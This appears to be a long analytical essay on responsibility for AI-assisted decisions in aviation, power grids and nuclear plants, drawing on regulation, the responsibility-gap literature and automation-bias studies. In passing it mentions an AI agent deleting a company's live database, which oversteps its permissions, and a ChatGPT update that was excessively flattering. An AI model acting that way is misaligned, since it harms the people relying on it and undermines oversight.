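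mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee such a system. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" watches in place of a person. Delegated oversight may well be safer than a bored human, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if both systems miss a danger. The candidates then are the firms that built them, the airline that bought them and the regulator that approved the pair.

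EASA's conference paper, three months later, suggests questions for regulators to raise in early talks with companies that want to use AI. They include who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation, and whether the human's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Regulators would hardly need to ask each applicant who is responsible if a rule already settled it. EASA may still have its own view, though, and the right answer may differ between a drone and an airliner.

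There may be time to write one. The head of training at a Spanish flying school told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. These dates come from the trainer, not from EASA, and AI forecasts that look this far ahead have a poor record.

### Sole authority for pilots

Pilots' unions would rather aviation did not reach Level 3. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their joint position in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025). They argue that an AI system should offer the pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and show how it arrived at those options and how confident it is in them. The pilot should choose one or none, start any action, and be able to override automation that relies on the AI system. ECA told Halldale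 that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that might grant AI systems even limited operational authority. ECA's position would exclude Level 2B as well as Level 3.

The unions' best argument is that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision and nobody knows how liability divides between them, the pilot may choose whatever is easiest to defend afterwards. A captain who doubts the system's advice might follow it anyway, because "the computer recommended it" sounds better at a hearing than "I had a feeling". The unions cite no cases, but the incentive is easy to recognise from other jobs.

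The unions also argue that as long as pilots are accountable for AI-assisted decisions, they must have matching control, understanding and authority. A regulator could satisfy this either by leaving control with the pilot or by reducing the pilot's accountability as control passes to the machine. The unions accept only the first option. They have an interest in keeping decisions with pilots, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

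The demand for options is harder to reconcile with existing practice. TCAS gives one instruction, and a list of options would be worse with half a minute left before a collision. The unions want AI systems to have no more authority than any normal aircraft system, but TCAS is a normal aircraft system, and it can take priority over a human controller. A better objection to an AI version of TCAS would be that nobody has shown in advance what it will do in each kind of encounter.

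ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what an AI system showed a pilot at any moment, but they also want strict limits on using pilots' data in criminal or administrative proceedings. These aims are in tension because the same recording could show both that the system misled the pilot and that the pilot ignored a warning. Just culture offers a way to handle such recordings, but it works only if the manufacturer has to hand over its own records too.

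### A role for the data centre but not for the adviser

NERC, which makes rules for the grid, has gone less far. In a November 2024 white paper, it said that a human operator should have the final input when AI supports real-time operations, but it declined to say who bears the risk if the AI's output is wrong.

Load forecasting, one of the paper's examples, shows why the second point matters. Grid companies use demand forecasts to decide, hours ahead, which power stations to have ready. Suppose an AI forecast is too low and the evening operator finds too little generation running. The operator has the final input on what to do next, which may mean cutting off customers, but the decision that caused the shortage came that morning. Even the morning shift could have overruled the forecast only with another forecast or a hunch.

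NERC's later work on AI has mostly dealt with a different problem, how much electricity AI uses. Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, describes voluntary guidance on data centres and other large users, whose demand can change quickly, in its *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*. NERC has also issued an alert about such sites at its most serious level, and plans to file mandatory standards with FERC by the end of 2026.

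NERC needs to know whom such standards bind before it can enforce them. A compliance update by PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, sets out new definitions for this purpose. A "Computational Load Operator" runs a site that houses mainly computing equipment for uses such as training AI or mining cryptocurrency, and a "Computational Load Owner" owns and maintains the site. The industry can therefore create a named role for a new kind of participant, but it has not created one for the supplier of an AI system that advises the control room.

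Some older standards help a little. NERC requires companies to have a procedure for judging the quality of the real-time data and analysis operators rely on, and to show operators the results. This requirement might have exposed the out-of-date limit in the winter power cut, though a company could argue that a line limit copied from a database isn't real-time data.

The EU goes further on paper. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, its AI Act counts AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. Such systems need human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and, where relevant, built-in limits that the system can't override. Companies must also report serious incidents. Because laws of this kind seldom go into operational detail, Sharma and Pursiainen turn to voluntary standards for it, including one from 2024 on how control passes between an AI system and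 a person. A grid company that followed all these rules and standards would have a much better control room, but it could still be unclear whether the designer, the operator or the owner should answer for a bad recommendation.

### Automation as part of the plant

American nuclear rules contain little that is specifically about AI. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) sets out levels much like EASA's. The lowest is AI that offers insights, and the highest is machine decisions with no human intervention. But the plan is for the regulator's own staff and puts no duties on plants. In 2024 the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit laboratory, examined NRC rules and guidance for gaps that AI might expose. One category of gap it found was "implied manual actions", where the text is written on the assumption that a person will do something.

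The older rules on reactors restrict who may handle the controls, but some reactors have long been able to move their control rods automatically within limits. Regulators approve this machinery as part of the plant and don't treat it as a stand-in for an operator. The same approach could cover an AI controller if its maker could show how it would behave. Remote operation is harder to allow under these rules because they also require a licensed operator at the controls.

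The newer, optional rules, known as Part 53, are more flexible. The NRC's October 2024 proposal included a lighter form of licence for operators at plants whose safety doesn't depend on human action. The company, not the NRC, would test these operators under an NRC-approved programme. Part 53 also contains the rule that lets automation block unsafe requests to change a plant's output.

Unlike EASA's drafts and NERC's white paper, that short provision both lets a machine make a decision without a human's approval and names the party responsible for the decision. That party is the plant's licence holder, which has the money to pay for mistakes and the time to choose its equipment carefully, rather than whoever is on shift. Like the rule on TCAS, though, the provision covers one narrow task, which an ordinary control system can perform without AI.

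Nuclear rules also cover suppliers to some extent. A firm that sells safety-related parts must tell the NRC about any defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, and its directors can face penalties if they knowingly fail to report one. An AI assistant that only gave advice would probably fall outside this rule unless the plant relied on it for safety.

### The eight parts compared

In the table below, "present" means a rule in force does the job even when a machine makes or shares the decision. "Partial" means a rule does some of the job, or only a draft or guidance would do it. "Absent" means nothing does the job for the machine's share. The aviation column draws on European and American rules, and the other two columns draw on American rules.

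| Part | Aviation | Power grids | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named role | Partial: EASA keeps the user accountable up to Level 2 and leaves Level 3 open | Partial: NERC's standards name a certified operator, but nobody for the AI system | Present: the Code of Federal Regulations makes the licence holder answer for automated refusals |
| Proof of competence | Partial: EASA has drafted specifications for testing AI systems | Absent: NERC certifies operators but not the software that advises them | Partial: the NRC reviews safety software but has no test designed for AI |
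| Matching authority | Partial: EASA gives Level 2B users partial authority and full accountability | Partial: NERC's white paper favours human final input but binds nobody | Present: NRC licence conditions require the operator's consent to actions that could affect the reactor's power |
| Duty to obey, with grounds for refusal | Partial: EASA expects users to be able to override, but not when they should | Absent: FERC's definition of an order covers only commands from staff | Partial: the Code of Federal Regulations lets automation refuse unsafe requests to change output |
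| Handover | Partial: EASA asks manufacturers to document who has which task | Absent: NERC's rule on repeating orders covers only speech between people | Absent: the Code of Federal Regulations covers handover between shifts, not between operator and machine |
| Records | Partial: EASA's proposal would require traceable records, as Halldale reports | Partial: NERC requires voice recordings, which omit what the AI system read | Partial: the NRC requires many plant records, but none specific to AI |
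| Independent investigation | Present: the NTSB investigates crashes whatever the cause | Present: NERC investigates blackouts whatever the cause, though it also writes the standards | Present: the NRC investigates events whatever the cause, though it also licensed the plant |
| Sanctions on person and organisation | Partial: the FAA can penalise pilots and airlines, but ECA and IFALPA find shared liability unclear | Partial: NERC can seek fines for grid companies but not for AI suppliers | Partial: the NRC can penalise operators and plants, but suppliers only in limited cases |

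Several of these grades are debatable, and a stricter reader would mark EASA's drafts as absent until they become law. Investigation carries over best, because investigators start from the accident and trace its causes, whatever they are. Handover carries over worst, because its rules govern what people say to each other. An AI system may give no sign that its advice has become unreliable when conditions change, so those rules don't help.

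Grid rules require companies to follow a human's order, and they also list the grounds for refusing it. No such rule requires an operator to follow an AI recommendation, so the operator is free to reject it, but has no list of accepted grounds for doing so. An operator who rejects a recommendation therefore has to justify the refusal without that list if a line then fails, and one who accepts a bad recommendation can't claim to have been under orders.

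### Missing rules and rules that point at the nearest person

Almost no rules assign responsibility for the machine's share of a decision. Outside a few narrow automated functions, no binding rule in these industries sets how good an AI adviser must be, when a person should follow it, how control passes back to the person, or what the supplier owes if the advice is wrong. Legislators can write such rules, and in some countries they have done so for self-driving vehicles.

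In all three industries, somebody would almost always have to answer, so the phrase is misleading if it suggests that nobody would. The old rules still name a pilot in command, a certified operator or a licence holder, and they have no exception for bad advice from a computer. The closest thing to an exception is the pilots' defence of reasonable reliance, but the legal cases behind it concern relying on other people.

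These faults need different repairs. If a rule is missing, someone has to write it, and until then each party may believe that another is checking. If a rule puts all the responsibility on the nearest human, people can quickly say who is responsible, but they may pick the wrong person. Adding more rules of that kind would make the problem worse. For example, requiring a human to approve every AI recommendation would make someone responsible for each one without making any of them easier to judge.

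Both faults are present in the winter power cut. If it had happened under NERC's rules, the operator would have been certified and on the schedule, and would have had the final say. An inquiry could easily have found who accepted the recommendation. NERC could also have asked the company for its procedures on line limits and data quality, and perhaps sought a fine. But no NERC standard required the manager to test the assistant before putting it into service, or the software firm to warn customers that the assistant didn't check for out-of-date limits. The manager and the firm had fewer specific duties than the operator, even though they had months to prevent the mistake and the operator had only a few minutes.

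## Why have the human rules not carried over to machines?

Legislators and regulators could have given the manager and the software firm more duties, but mostly they haven't. One explanation, which philosophers have argued over for twenty years, is that learning machines take away the control and knowledge people need to be responsible, so no rule could name the right person. Another is that rules for people rely on licences, reputation, conscience and punishment, none of which works on a machine. A more mundane explanation is that aviation, power and nuclear energy spent decades building institutions that AI doesn't have yet.

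If learning machines leave nobody responsible, stricter rules would punish innocent people. But regulators could start writing fair rules now if the institutions are the only thing missing.

### Matthias and the learning lift

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with responsibility for ordinary machines. Operators can learn from the manual what a machine will do, which gives them control of it and makes them responsible for using it. Someone who burns down the house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible.

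No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will fall to a minimum eventually, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias generalises from such cases in five steps:

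1. Programmers are losing control over what they make. They write every line of a conventional program, but they only train a neural network, and they can't read the information stored in it.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, because it picks up new patterns from the people and situations it meets.
3. A machine that has to adapt must learn while it works, and learning by trial and error involves mistakes.
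4. People often can't supervise the machine, because it knows more than they do, works too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as traffic control or medical diagnosis.

If responsibility requires control, then nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what these machines do. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, reduce this argument to two premises: learning makes a machine very hard to control and predict, and people are responsible only for machines they can control and predict well enough. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault and that society spreads their cost through taxes and insurance, but the worry is that such cases will become common.

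The third step fits poorly with the systems regulators are now considering. EASA's proposal leaves out AI that keeps learning in use, and many developers fix a model's internal settings before they release it. A fixed network is still hard to interpret, so the first step still holds. But the maker can test the same network the customer will use, so ignorance is a weaker excuse.

Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. Knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance doesn't rule out errors, so Matthias concludes that such figures can't settle who is responsible. But people hold engineers to a failure rate even though engineers can't say which bolt in a bridge will fail.

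The fifth step matters more to the argument than it seems to. If people could do without a learning machine, whoever chose to use it would have to answer for that choice. Lifts are an odd example of a learning machine that people need, because office towers operated for decades with lifts that didn't learn.

In the winter power cut, learning had nothing to do with the mistake. The out-of-date limit would have misled a spreadsheet just as badly.

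### Sparrow's weapon

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, uses a similar argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that using fully autonomous weapons would be unethical. In his example, an AI system flying an aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers it knows have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates to put on trial instead.

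The programmers of an autonomous weapon are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the more it can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares holding them responsible for those choices to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

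Sparrow argues that if a weapon really selects its own targets, at some point it becomes unfair to hold the commander responsible for its choices. The commander looks like a better candidate because officers who fire long-range artillery accept that some shells will go astray, but a shell doesn't select its target.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. People could imprison, damage or destroy it, but Sparrow holds that this is punishment only if the machine suffers in a way that people find morally compelling. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so armies shouldn't use the weapon if nobody can.

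Much of the argument depends on imagining a machine autonomous enough that its makers are not to blame, but not autonomous enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow concedes that even very advanced AI would probably fall in a "grey area" between the two. A weapon that makes a bad decision because of its training is more like a defective product than a grown-up child, so the makers and the commander may be responsible after all.

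Sparrow's remarks about human approval apply more directly to control rooms. Requiring approval would avoid the problem for a while, but armies will be tempted to drop the requirement as battles speed up and enemies attack radio links. Even with approval, a fighter pilot may rely on an AI system to tell friend from foe. If the system is wrong, it's unclear whether the pilot is responsible for the attack, and the night operator was in much the same position.

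### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of several gaps. The last column below applies the paper's list of gaps to the power cut.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | In the power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A car crash that nobody could individually predict or prevent | Each contributor has a partial excuse |
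| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | A doctor who can't give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | The operator can't say why the assistant advised the cut |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain themselves to citizens | A government that relies on a private firm's AI | A regulator may be unable to explain how it judged the assistant |
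| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | Engineers who look only at the technical benefits | Nobody thinks that checking the limits is their job |

Machine learning is only one cause of gaps in blame. When a welfare office automates its decisions, discretion passes from officials who meet claimants to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who couldn't or wouldn't explain why their benefit systems had failed in some US states. Bureaucracies and large companies also left gaps in blame long before machine learning existed.

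The gap in active responsibility is most relevant to the missing rules, because someone can close it by assigning duties. Deciding who checks the line limits doesn't require a theory of free will. The gap in culpability is harder to close, since no rule can make a blameless person blameworthy. Following the philosopher John Danaher, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that when people want to blame someone and can't find anyone who deserves it, they may settle for a scapegoat.

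### Is there a gap at all?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous drone has it. On Himmelreich's definition, you control an outcome if you could give an order and, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if you gave it and wouldn't if you didn't. The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs a particular column of surrendering soldiers, but does control whether anyone in the area faces the risk of a wrongful strike, provided that keeping the drone on the ground was a real option.

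This is a good answer to the claim that nobody has enough control. It also fits the manager in the power cut, who chose whether operators would get advice based on old data, though not which homes would lose power. But blame for taking a risk may be much milder than blame for a killing. Himmelreich also sets the knowledge condition aside, so someone who controlled a risk without being able to see it may still have an excuse.

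Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but doubts that they matter. An engineer who releases an unpredictable vehicle without trying to identify its risks is to blame if it injures someone, however autonomous it is. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. This answers the fear that AI will let people be careless without consequences. It also means that those who believe in gaps need to explain what kind of conduct a machine's autonomy excuses.

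Königs is also unpersuaded by Sparrow's claim that killing people when no one is responsible for their deaths treats them like vermin. He argues that an army can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments or, better, killing fewer civilians.

Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is mostly a point about words, since Königs could say "blameless accidents" instead of "gaps".

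A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as careless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise it against the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI to bridges. A bridge can collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took reasonable precautions. But engineers have agreed standards for bridges, and it is disputed whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. The same objection applies to Königs's reply. Until someone sets a standard of care for AI advisers, the firm that left out the check for old limits can claim to have been careful enough. The reply may well succeed as philosophy, but it replaces a puzzle about blame with the practical problem of missing standards.

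Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps, because either no one is to blame for a harm or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is how to build machines whose risk is morally acceptable.

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), also denies that the technology creates a gap, but for a different reason. He thinks some of the ways people hold each other responsible can extend to machines. We can impose sanctions on an AI system, correct its bad habits and see that it improves. This contradicts Sparrow's premise that responsibility needs a subject who can suffer. Retraining the grid assistant would be worthwhile, but it seems closer to maintenance than to holding anyone responsible, and it wouldn't give the resident in hospital an answer.

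Others think too many people are responsible. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame but owes the parents an answer, and it would be appalling to just walk away. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they did nothing wrong. With a self-driving lorry, that could mean engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and the owner.

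Kiener's argument is appealing, but it applies only to those who already had a duty to guard against the harm. Lorry drivers clearly have one. The software firm insisted that checking the limits was the customer's job, so the argument would apply to the firm only if a rule, or at least a settled professional norm, gave it such a duty. Explanations from dozens of people may also satisfy the parents less than one from whoever made the most important decision.

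Lang and colleagues want clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies each to volunteer for a share of responsibility beyond the blame they deserve. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record classifies it as benign. The radiologist defers to the system, and the patient dies. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, goes further and argues that computing professionals have an ethical duty to take responsibility for their systems even when they are blameless. Some would accept that responsibility, but many would first ask a lawyer, who would probably advise against it.

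### The word "autonomous"

Other critics think the puzzle comes partly from the language. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without instructions at each step, while philosophers in the tradition of Kant mean the capacity to give oneself moral laws. They argue that no AI system has this moral capacity, but that the word lets companies talk as if their systems did. If an AI agent deletes a company's live database, saying that it acted autonomously sounds like an explanation but leaves out who gave it permission to delete things, who trained it and who put it to work. The philosopher Michael Robillard concludes that there are no killer robots, "just us", in a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics.

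This criticism applies more strongly to Sparrow than to Matthias, whose argument is about control and prediction and doesn't depend on the word "autonomous". Finding the human choices also doesn't show that any of the people who made them could have foreseen the harm. Medsker and Virmani themselves believe that a real problem remains even with clearer language, because no single person controls every step, and the systems act faster than people can step in and don't fit existing norms.

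Even if Matthias is right about blame, his argument doesn't explain why the rules are missing. Many rules assign duties and costs without blaming anyone. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and American nuclear plants must carry insurance whether or not they are at fault. A legislator who believed in the responsibility gap could still require the software firm to warn its customers.

### Can a machine hold a responsibility?

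The rules for people rely on people caring what happens to themselves and to others. Pilots are on board the aircraft they fly, so a crash would endanger them too. A reactor operator can lose a licence that took years to earn, and an operator with a conscience may ring the maintenance desk about an odd reading even if no procedure requires it. An AI system has no career to lose, and it will query an odd reading only if someone has designed or trained it to.

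All this is true, but it only partly explains why the human rules have not carried over to machines. Regulators have approved machines for as long as they have licensed people, and they can withdraw that approval. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX around the world in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. The grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars. A penalty on a machine works by affecting the people who own or sell it. The safest industries also put limited trust in punishment even for people, as just culture shows.

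Testing is harder to carry over. An examiner who sees a reactor operator handle several emergencies well can expect the operator to manage a similar one, because people who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones. An AI system can do well on difficult cases and then fail on one that a trainee would find easy. A licence for an AI adviser would therefore need a different kind of exam, probably with far more cases and with checks after the system goes into use.

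Some researchers would give AI systems limited responsibilities. Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?* summarises work by Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, Gianfranco Basti and Tobias Holstein, who treat responsibility as a role within a larger system of people and machines. An AI system's role might be to monitor equipment, assess risks or check decisions. In their design, one AI system learns from people how to behave, and another checks its actions before it takes them.

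They state that this is not moral or legal responsibility, so they aren't contradicting Sparrow. The idea is useful as engineering, because "The assistant must reject any line limit that nobody has confirmed this month" is a clear and testable task. But if the checking system fails, somebody else still has to explain why, and calling this responsibility invites misunderstanding. The university's own summary begins with the claim that AI systems "must share the burden of accountability", which is more than the researchers' definition supports.

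### The rise and fall of electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to examine several ways of handling liability. These included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

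The law already gives legal status to some things that, like machines, have no feelings. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits, and maritime courts have long let people bring claims against a ship itself.

In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the European Commission opposing a proposal to give robots legal personality. They argued that the proposal rested on an overestimate of what robots could do and that it was wrong both legally and ethically. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that people could use such legal persons to shield themselves from liability.

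The main difficulty with holding an electronic person liable is money. A claimant can have a ship seized and sold, but a copy of a computer program may be worth nothing. An electronic person would have only the funds that its owner or maker gave it. If those funds were enough to cover any likely damage, ordinary insurance would serve the same purpose, and if they weren't, victims would not be fully compensated while the owner blamed the robot.

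In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission concluded that electronic personhood was unnecessary because existing people and organisations could be held responsible for the harm. The Parliament also changed its position, resolving in October 2020 that AI systems "have neither legal personality nor human conscience". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that new liability rules can compensate victims without keeping anyone morally responsible for how the system behaves, an objection that would apply even to a well-funded robot.

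### Rules that followed accidents

The history of the older industries may explain the missing rules if neither learning nor the lack of a conscience does. Many of those industries' institutions were created after a disaster. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA. American utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a blackout in 1965 had cut off about 30 million people. Congress made TCAS compulsory in 1987, the year after a collision over Cerritos, a suburb of Los Angeles.

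After such accidents, official investigators could demand evidence and publish what they found. Few investigators have these powers over AI outside the industries that already had them. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies heavily on press reports and can't compel companies to hand over evidence. Companies may therefore learn very little from one another's mistakes.

The older industries also have relatively few members. The United States has fewer than 100 working power reactors, and the NRC knows who runs each of them. But anyone with a bank card can use a general-purpose AI model, often without telling its developer what they are using it for.

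### Suppliers, updates and small print

AI systems often have long supply chains, and with general-purpose AI there is usually no one company that has to answer for the whole system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a partly automated car that depends on its driver, the car maker, a software company, a machine-learning supplier and data from other drivers, and on the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Aviation manages with thousands of suppliers for each airliner because one company holds the certificate for the whole design and has to answer for it. With general-purpose AI, the developer doesn't know about the customer's database, and the customer can't see inside the developer's model.

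Frequent updates make this worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, tested whether two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 model, released three months apart, could tell if numbers were prime. The earlier version was right 84% of the time and the later one 51%. Critics replied that the model's behavior had changed more than its abilities, but a change in behavior can still cause problems for a company that relies on the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so a grid company could limit the problem by asking to do so.

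Contracts tend to leave the customer with the risk. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. The MIT licence, which many developers use for free software, excludes liability altogether.

Power companies limit their liability too. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on a dark staircase in a block of flats. The state's highest court ruled in 1985 that the electricity company, Con Edison, owed the tenant nothing, because its customer for the stair lighting was the landlord. The court feared that a wider duty would expose the company to crushing liability. A mature industry can therefore limit what it owes victims and still have strict safety rules. Contract terms matter more in AI because there is often no regulator to impose duties that the contract leaves out.

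AI firms have reasons to keep responsibility vague. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that technology companies hide how their products work to stop rivals from copying them and to keep customers dependent on them. Medsker and Virmani argue that firms sell systems as autonomous while relying on largely unseen human workers to correct them, which can leave those workers liable when something goes wrong. Such a worker is a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

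In 2024, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

Some firms have instead accepted responsibility openly. Volvo announced in 2015 that it would accept full liability for its cars when they were driving themselves. Clear responsibility can be a selling point if customers would otherwise be afraid to buy. The evidence shows that firms often benefit from vagueness about responsibility, but not how far they have caused it. For example, industry groups opposed the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue. The Commission dropped it in 2025, but said it did so because it saw no prospect of agreement.

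### Self-driving cars and power grids compared

Several legislatures have written rules for self-driving cars, even though these cars use learned models, have long supply chains and can't feel guilty. So none of those features makes fair rules impossible. Roads already had licensing authorities, compulsory insurance and police who attend crashes, and a crash is hard to keep secret. This supports the institutional explanation, though public fear of driverless cars may also have helped bring the rules about.

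This explanation fits power grids less well. They have decades of investigated blackouts and a limited number of regulated companies, but still no rule about the quality of an AI adviser. Part of the reason may be that grid rules tend to follow blackouts, and there may not yet have been one that forced regulators to look at AI advice. Another part is that the law that makes NERC's standards enforceable covers the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, but not a firm that only sells them software.

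NERC has already worked around this problem in cybersecurity. In 2016, FERC told it to write a standard on risks from suppliers, while accepting that the standard couldn't bind the suppliers. Since 2020, grid companies have had to assess those risks when they buy equipment and software for their more important control systems. NERC could use the same method to make companies test an AI assistant before operators rely on it. The manager in the power cut would then have a specific duty, and the software firm's customer would have good reason to ask about old limits.

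## Can a human supervisor fairly carry the responsibility?

Even a well-tested AI assistant will sometimes be wrong in use, so most policies on AI also keep a person in charge of it. A person can notice things that nobody programmed the machine to look for, and can explain themselves afterwards. Whether that person can fairly carry the responsibility depends on what the job lets them see and do, and on how well people generally do jobs like it.

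### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs information about what the machine is doing, time to consider it, the competence to judge it and real power to stop it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) states this more exactly as four conditions. The supervisor must have *causal power*, which means that some action available to them would prevent the harm, and *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose that action. They also need *self-control*, the ability to decide on the action and carry it out, and *fitting intentions*, because someone who doesn't care about a risk won't do much to reduce it.

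Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. If so, it is unfair to blame a supervisor who is useless as a safeguard, unless their only failing was not wanting to do the job.

Lack of time can keep a supervisor from meeting several of these conditions. With a few seconds' warning, they may not understand the problem, and an override that works only for an instant hardly gives them causal power. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles may also have so little to do that a normal person's mind would wander, which Sterz and colleagues count as a loss of self-control.

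They distinguish fake options, such as a broken stop button, from real but unattractive ones, such as stopping a whole production line. On this account, the night operator in the winter power cut probably had a real option to reject the assistant's advice, and the operator's main problem was a lack of knowledge.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, ask whether the relevant information is available and whether the supervisor notices it and interprets it correctly. The operator's screen didn't show the age of the line limit, so better training in reading it wouldn't have helped. Gaube and colleagues also want slower layers of oversight behind the person on shift, such as developers who look for patterns over days or weeks. A database that ran weeks behind was a problem for one of those layers to handle.

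### How often people accept wrong advice

Some experiments have found that wrong AI suggestions make people much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The AI product was simulated, and a real one with that error rate might not keep its users' trust for long.

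*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the rest. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

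That average includes three cases with correct advice, so the effect of the faulty advice was probably larger. But the comparison group had correct AI advice on every case instead of working without AI, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping that group rather than faulty advice misleading the other.

Other studies have found much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, the rate of automation bias "in its purest form" was about 7%. The pathologists did better overall with AI support, and tended to stick to their initial assessments whether the AI system was right or wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, and the cadets' training and experience didn't seem to reduce this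 mistake.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The choice of participants may explain some of the difference. Several of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers, who judged matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

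This is encouraging for control rooms, but the radiologists and the Pakistani doctors were professionals too. The outcome probably also depends on whether people form a view before they see the machine's. The pathologists had an initial assessment to defend, whereas the night operator saw the problem and the recommended solution at the same time.

These figures also matter for fairness because they can inform the substitution test used in just culture. One person's acceptance of a piece of wrong advice is poor evidence of carelessness if half of experienced professionals would also accept it, and much better evidence if only one in twenty would.

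### What reduces the effect

People are much better at telling good advice from bad when they quickly find out whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed reasoning questions with an advisor, usually an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded people no more often than the wrong one (38% and 48% of the time, respectively).

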